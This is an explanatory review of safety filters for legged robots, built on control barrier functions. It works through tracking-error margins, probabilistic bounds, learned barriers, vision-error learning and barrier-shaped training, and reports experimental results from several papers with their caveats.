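Legged robots can also fail by falling over, and a badly timed stop can cause a fall. In the simplest model of walking, an inverted pendulum, a humanoid walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground comes to rest only if its next foot lands about 27 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If the foot lands closer, the robot tips forward over it and has to take another step.

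Most filters leave balance to the walking controller, which is often a neural network trained in simulation. The filter models the robot as a point with a commanded velocity, or as a unicycle, and corrects only the requested speed and turn rate. The barrier for this reduced-order model needs just two or three position variables, but the model leaves out falls and errors in following commands.

### From tracking error to collision

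Suppose a walking robot approaches the wall. For a point with a commanded velocity, the plain distance h = d is a valid barrier, and with γ = 1 the filter caps the commanded speed at v_cmd = d. The real speed v follows the command with a lag:

v̇ = −λ(v − v_cmd).

The robot starts 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, exactly at the cap, and the planner keeps asking for full speed. If λ = 2 per second, the distance works out as

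d = 2e^(−t) cos t,

which reaches zero after 1.6 seconds. The robot hits the wall at 0.42 m/s, although every command satisfied the barrier condition for the point. With λ = 4, it never reaches the wall. The legs in this example have to respond at least four times as fast as γ.

Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, restate a theorem that covers the full robot. It requires the tracking error to start small relative to h and then to shrink at a rate faster than γ. In the wall example the error starts at zero but grows, because the cap keeps falling while the robot lags behind it. Compton and colleagues say that tracking without a lasting error never happens in practice, so they subtract a margin δ from the cap:

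v_cmd ≤ γd − δ.

If the engineer sets δ to the largest speed error in the run above, 0.64 m/s, the robot stops 64 cm from the wall. A simulation of the whole approach shows that a δ of 0.15 m/s is enough. With that value, the robot comes within 2 cm of the wall and settles 15 cm away.

Compton and colleagues' predictive filter automates this search. It simulates the full robot from its current state, finds the worst violation of the barrier condition during the simulation, and raises the margin δ in proportion to that violation. The ideal δ is the smallest one that leaves no violation.

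The researchers tested the filter on ARCHER, a robot with 16 state variables that hops on one springy leg and controls its tilt with three flywheels. The barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle. Running the simulations during the trial limited updates of the margin δ to about five per second, too few to follow changes within a single hop. The researchers therefore also trained a network to predict δ from the robot's full state, and it ran at 100 Hz. They varied the simulated robot's centre of mass during training, because hopping is very sensitive to it, and penalised margins that were too small more heavily than margins that were too large. The network raises δ while the robot is in the air and lowers it sharply on landing.

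With the standard filter, ARCHER violated the safety constraint several times while crossing the obstacles. With each of the predictive filters, it stayed safe throughout the reported trial. The trial shows that the network can keep the robot safe with far less computation, but not that it is safer than the slow version, which also succeeded. The theorem covers the exact margin for a correct model, whereas the network learned from simulations of limited length.

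### What SHIELD's probability covers

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a probability distribution to describe a humanoid's tracking error, which varies from step to step. Their robot is the Unitree G1, which is 1.32 m tall with 23 motorised joints. They recorded about six minutes of walking for each of two walking controllers and trained a network to generate likely errors from the last four states and commands. The software subtracts the average error from the command, which improves tracking, and uses the spread of the errors to set a safety margin.

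The filter requires the barrier condition to hold on average:

E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ αh(x_k), with α between 0 and 1.

This is weak by itself. If a command leaves h at 2 nine times out of ten and at −1 the tenth time, the average is a comfortable 1.7. To limit the risk of leaving the safe set, let s_k be the shortfall at step k, the amount by which h ends up below its expected value. Then h(x_k) ≥ αh(x_{k−1}) − s_k, and repeating this back to the start gives

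h(x_k) ≥ αᵏh(x₀) − (s_k + αs_{k−1} + … + αᵏ⁻¹s₁).

The robot can leave the safe set only if the sum in brackets exceeds αᵏh(x₀). Shortfalls average zero, so this takes a run of bad luck. Suppose that no shortfall exceeds b and that the variance of h at each step is at most σ². Freedman's inequality then limits the probability of leaving within K steps:

P ≤ e^(a/b) (σ²K/m)^(m/b²), where a = αᴷh(x₀) and m = ab + σ²K.

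For K = 10, α = 0.99, b = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.02% if the robot starts at h = 1. If it starts at h = 0.1, the limit is at least 84% for every α. Near an obstacle, there may therefore be no setting that achieves the engineer's chosen risk.

SHIELD's limit on the probability of a safety violation applies to K steps, which last a tenth of a second in total in the simulations. The software then chooses a new α for the next K steps, and the risks add up. If the limit is 0.1% per interval, the limit for a one-minute walk is 60%.

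The bound also depends on estimates of σ, which Yang and colleagues took from their recordings, and b, which they took from the longest step they measured. They recorded the robot walking without obstacles, so the data may lack the errors that follow a sharp correction near an obstacle. Their proof covers a single obstacle, and they leave several obstacles to future work. The bound does not cover balance, because h is still positive when a robot falls over in open space.

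In the hardware trials, the G1 had to walk past one or more fixed obstacles. Without a filter, tracking errors made it hit an obstacle as it followed the planned path. With a standard filter, it either collided or took almost twice as long, depending on the filter's settings. With SHIELD, it walked past without contact. An operator also used a joystick to steer the G1 among people outdoors, sometimes directly at them. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or the smallest clearance.

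### A learned barrier for any walking controller

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, learn the barrier itself. They model a four-legged Unitree Go1 as a car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. They treat everything the model leaves out, including slipping feet and slow responses, as a bounded disturbance that always pushes in the worst direction.

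The researchers generated 1,000 random maps, each with its own disturbance limits, and computed each map's Hamilton-Jacobi value function on a grid. They then trained one network to reproduce these functions from the robot's state, the disturbance limits and a laser scan of 100 distances. Because the value function assumes the best possible response, the network does not need retraining for a new walking controller.

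During a run, the software compares the robot's position with the model's prediction from the robot's state two seconds earlier. Larger errors lead to larger disturbance limits, so the filter intervenes earlier on a slippery floor.

Before the trials, Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors at ten million states drawn from separate validation maps. Using conformal prediction, they found that the network overestimated the safety value by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of cases, so they set the filter to intervene whenever the predicted value fell to 0.49 m. In 100 simulated runs with a planner that ignores obstacles, removing this margin raised the collision rate from 8% to 55%. The 1% bound applies to errors on the validation maps and doesn't account for how the Go1 moves, and Lin and colleagues write that the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the real world.

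The robot then walked through a maze using five combinations of planner and walking controller. Each combination had ten runs on the ordinary floor and ten with an oil-soaked tarp just before the first obstacle. The table shows the total collisions. The last row is for Agile But Safe, an earlier learned filter that works with only one of the five controllers.

| Filter | Ordinary floor | Oily patch |
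|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Learned barrier with disturbance limits | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Agile But Safe | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With the controller that Agile But Safe was built for, the new filter had no collisions on the ordinary floor and one on the oily patch. Three of its 100 runs timed out.

The filter clearly helped, but a collision rate of 18% on the oily floor (95% confidence interval about 9% to 31%) is still high. Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to real disturbances that can exceed the estimated limit, a delay before the estimate reacts to a new surface, and errors by the network. The delay is a serious problem at speed because each estimate uses two seconds of motion, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 4 m.

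The filter was too cautious for narrow corridors, so for the corridor demonstrations the researchers removed the 0.49 m margin and ignored all laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The statistical check therefore did not apply to those demonstrations.

### When the cameras are wrong

A robot whose legs follow every command can still walk into a chair if its cameras overestimate the distance to it. Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) worked on this problem with a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, in *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision*.

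Stereo cameras infer distance from how far an object shifts between two images, since nearby objects shift more. The A1 carried three cameras in a row. The shift between the outer two should equal the sum of the shifts between neighbours, and a mismatch means that at least one measurement is wrong. A network learned which parts of an image tend to produce mismatches. It needs no true distances, so it can keep learning while the robot walks. (A mirror image would pass this test, because it shifts between the cameras just as a real object would.)

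The filter had a hand-written barrier that kept the robot 33 cm from any visible surface. It allowed for camera error with the measurement-robust condition of Dean and colleagues. In each of four places, the robot started about 1.3 m from an obstacle and received a command to walk towards it at 0.2 m/s. The obstacles were a tree, a backpack, a chair and a glass window. There was one run per filter in each place:

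- With the standard barrier condition, the robot walked into all four obstacles.
- With an error network trained beforehand, it stayed safe in all four places but kept too far away.
- With a network that kept learning, it came closer and sometimes crossed the 33 cm line slightly, then corrected itself. At the window it backed away.

If the standard and pretrained filters were equally good, all four collisions would occur with the standard filter by chance only about 1% of the time. Cosner and colleagues did not measure distance exactly during these runs and judged safety by a line of yellow tape on the floor. Their theoretical guarantee requires the network to predict the error distribution exactly and the filter to allow for every possible error, but in the trials the filter allowed for 99% of the predicted distribution.

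### Filtering the joints directly

A filter that corrects only walking speed cannot stop a robot that is tipping over from falling. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that acts on the target positions of all 12 joints of a Unitree Go2, whose task is to jump a 25 cm gap. The robot's model has 36 state variables. The filter accounts for falls because its failure set includes states in which the body tilts too far, the body comes too close to the ground, or any part other than a foot hits something.

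Computing ḣ from equations is impractical with so many variables and changing contacts. The researchers train a network Q(x, u, d) that predicts the worst future safety margin if the robot in state x takes command u while disturbance d pushes it. The filter can test any command by evaluating the network, without a gradient or a formula for the robot's motion. Training uses trial and error in simulation, where an adversary learns to push the robot with forces of up to 30 N.

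A barrier that only prevents falls would let the robot stay on the near side forever. The method therefore learns two value functions. The first identifies landing states from which the robot can stay upright on the far side. The second identifies states from which it can reach one of those landings safely. Oh and colleagues compared three filters in 1,000 simulated episodes each:

| What the barrier encodes | No failure | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe |
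|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach it and stay safe | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The original controller could only walk, so the crouch and the jump came from the filter. Safety filters are usually meant to change commands as little as possible, and adding new movements fits that description only loosely.

The theorem behind the third filter guarantees no failures from any state that the exact value functions classify as safe. Oh and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't automatically extend to learned value functions. In the 13% of episodes that failed, either the robot started in a state from which no command could have saved it, or the networks were wrong somewhere. The paper also shows a real Go2 jumping the gap and landing safely, but doesn't report the number of attempts.

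Other full-body filters enforce simpler limits with hand-written barriers. One from July 2026 uses a QP to adjust joint accelerations so that the robot respects limits on joint position, speed and torque and avoids collisions. On a Unitree H1 humanoid with a learned walking controller, it reduced violations by 92%, from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. These limits do not prevent falls, since a robot can topple with every joint inside its range.

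### Training with a barrier, then removing it

The group behind SHIELD has also used barriers only during training. In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot learns by trial and error while a filter corrects its commands. The learner's reward includes the term

min(∇h·v + γh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the velocity it proposed and v_safe is the filter's correction. The first part penalises violations of the barrier condition, and the rest penalises any difference from the corrected command. After training, the researchers remove the filter. They argue that noisy state estimates make a run-time filter hard to use on a real humanoid, and that a trained controller can learn to act safely despite the noise.

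The idea was tested on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often the point succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter kept | No filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A controller trained with the filter but not the reward learned to rely on the filter, and without it did worse than a controller that had never had one. The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the filter to the reward raised success by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, although the gap widened to about four points when the researchers disturbed the motion at random. Even the best controller failed about seven times as often without the filter.

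On hardware, a G1 trained this way avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, using a barrier based on the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. It climbed steps 30 cm high, while a robot whose controller was trained without the barrier caught its foot on them and stumbled. The paper does not report the number of attempts.

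Yang and colleagues prove a safety result for a point that follows the filter's commands. With a small enough time step, the barrier function h stays above its usual shrinking lower bound minus a small error. Once they remove the filter, nothing forces the controller's commands to satisfy the barrier condition, so the invariance guarantee no longer applies and the evidence for the controller's safety is its success rate. *HULK* (2026), which uses the same training method for humanoids that exert large forces while walking, states that the guarantee covers neither its approximate training filter nor the unfiltered controller.
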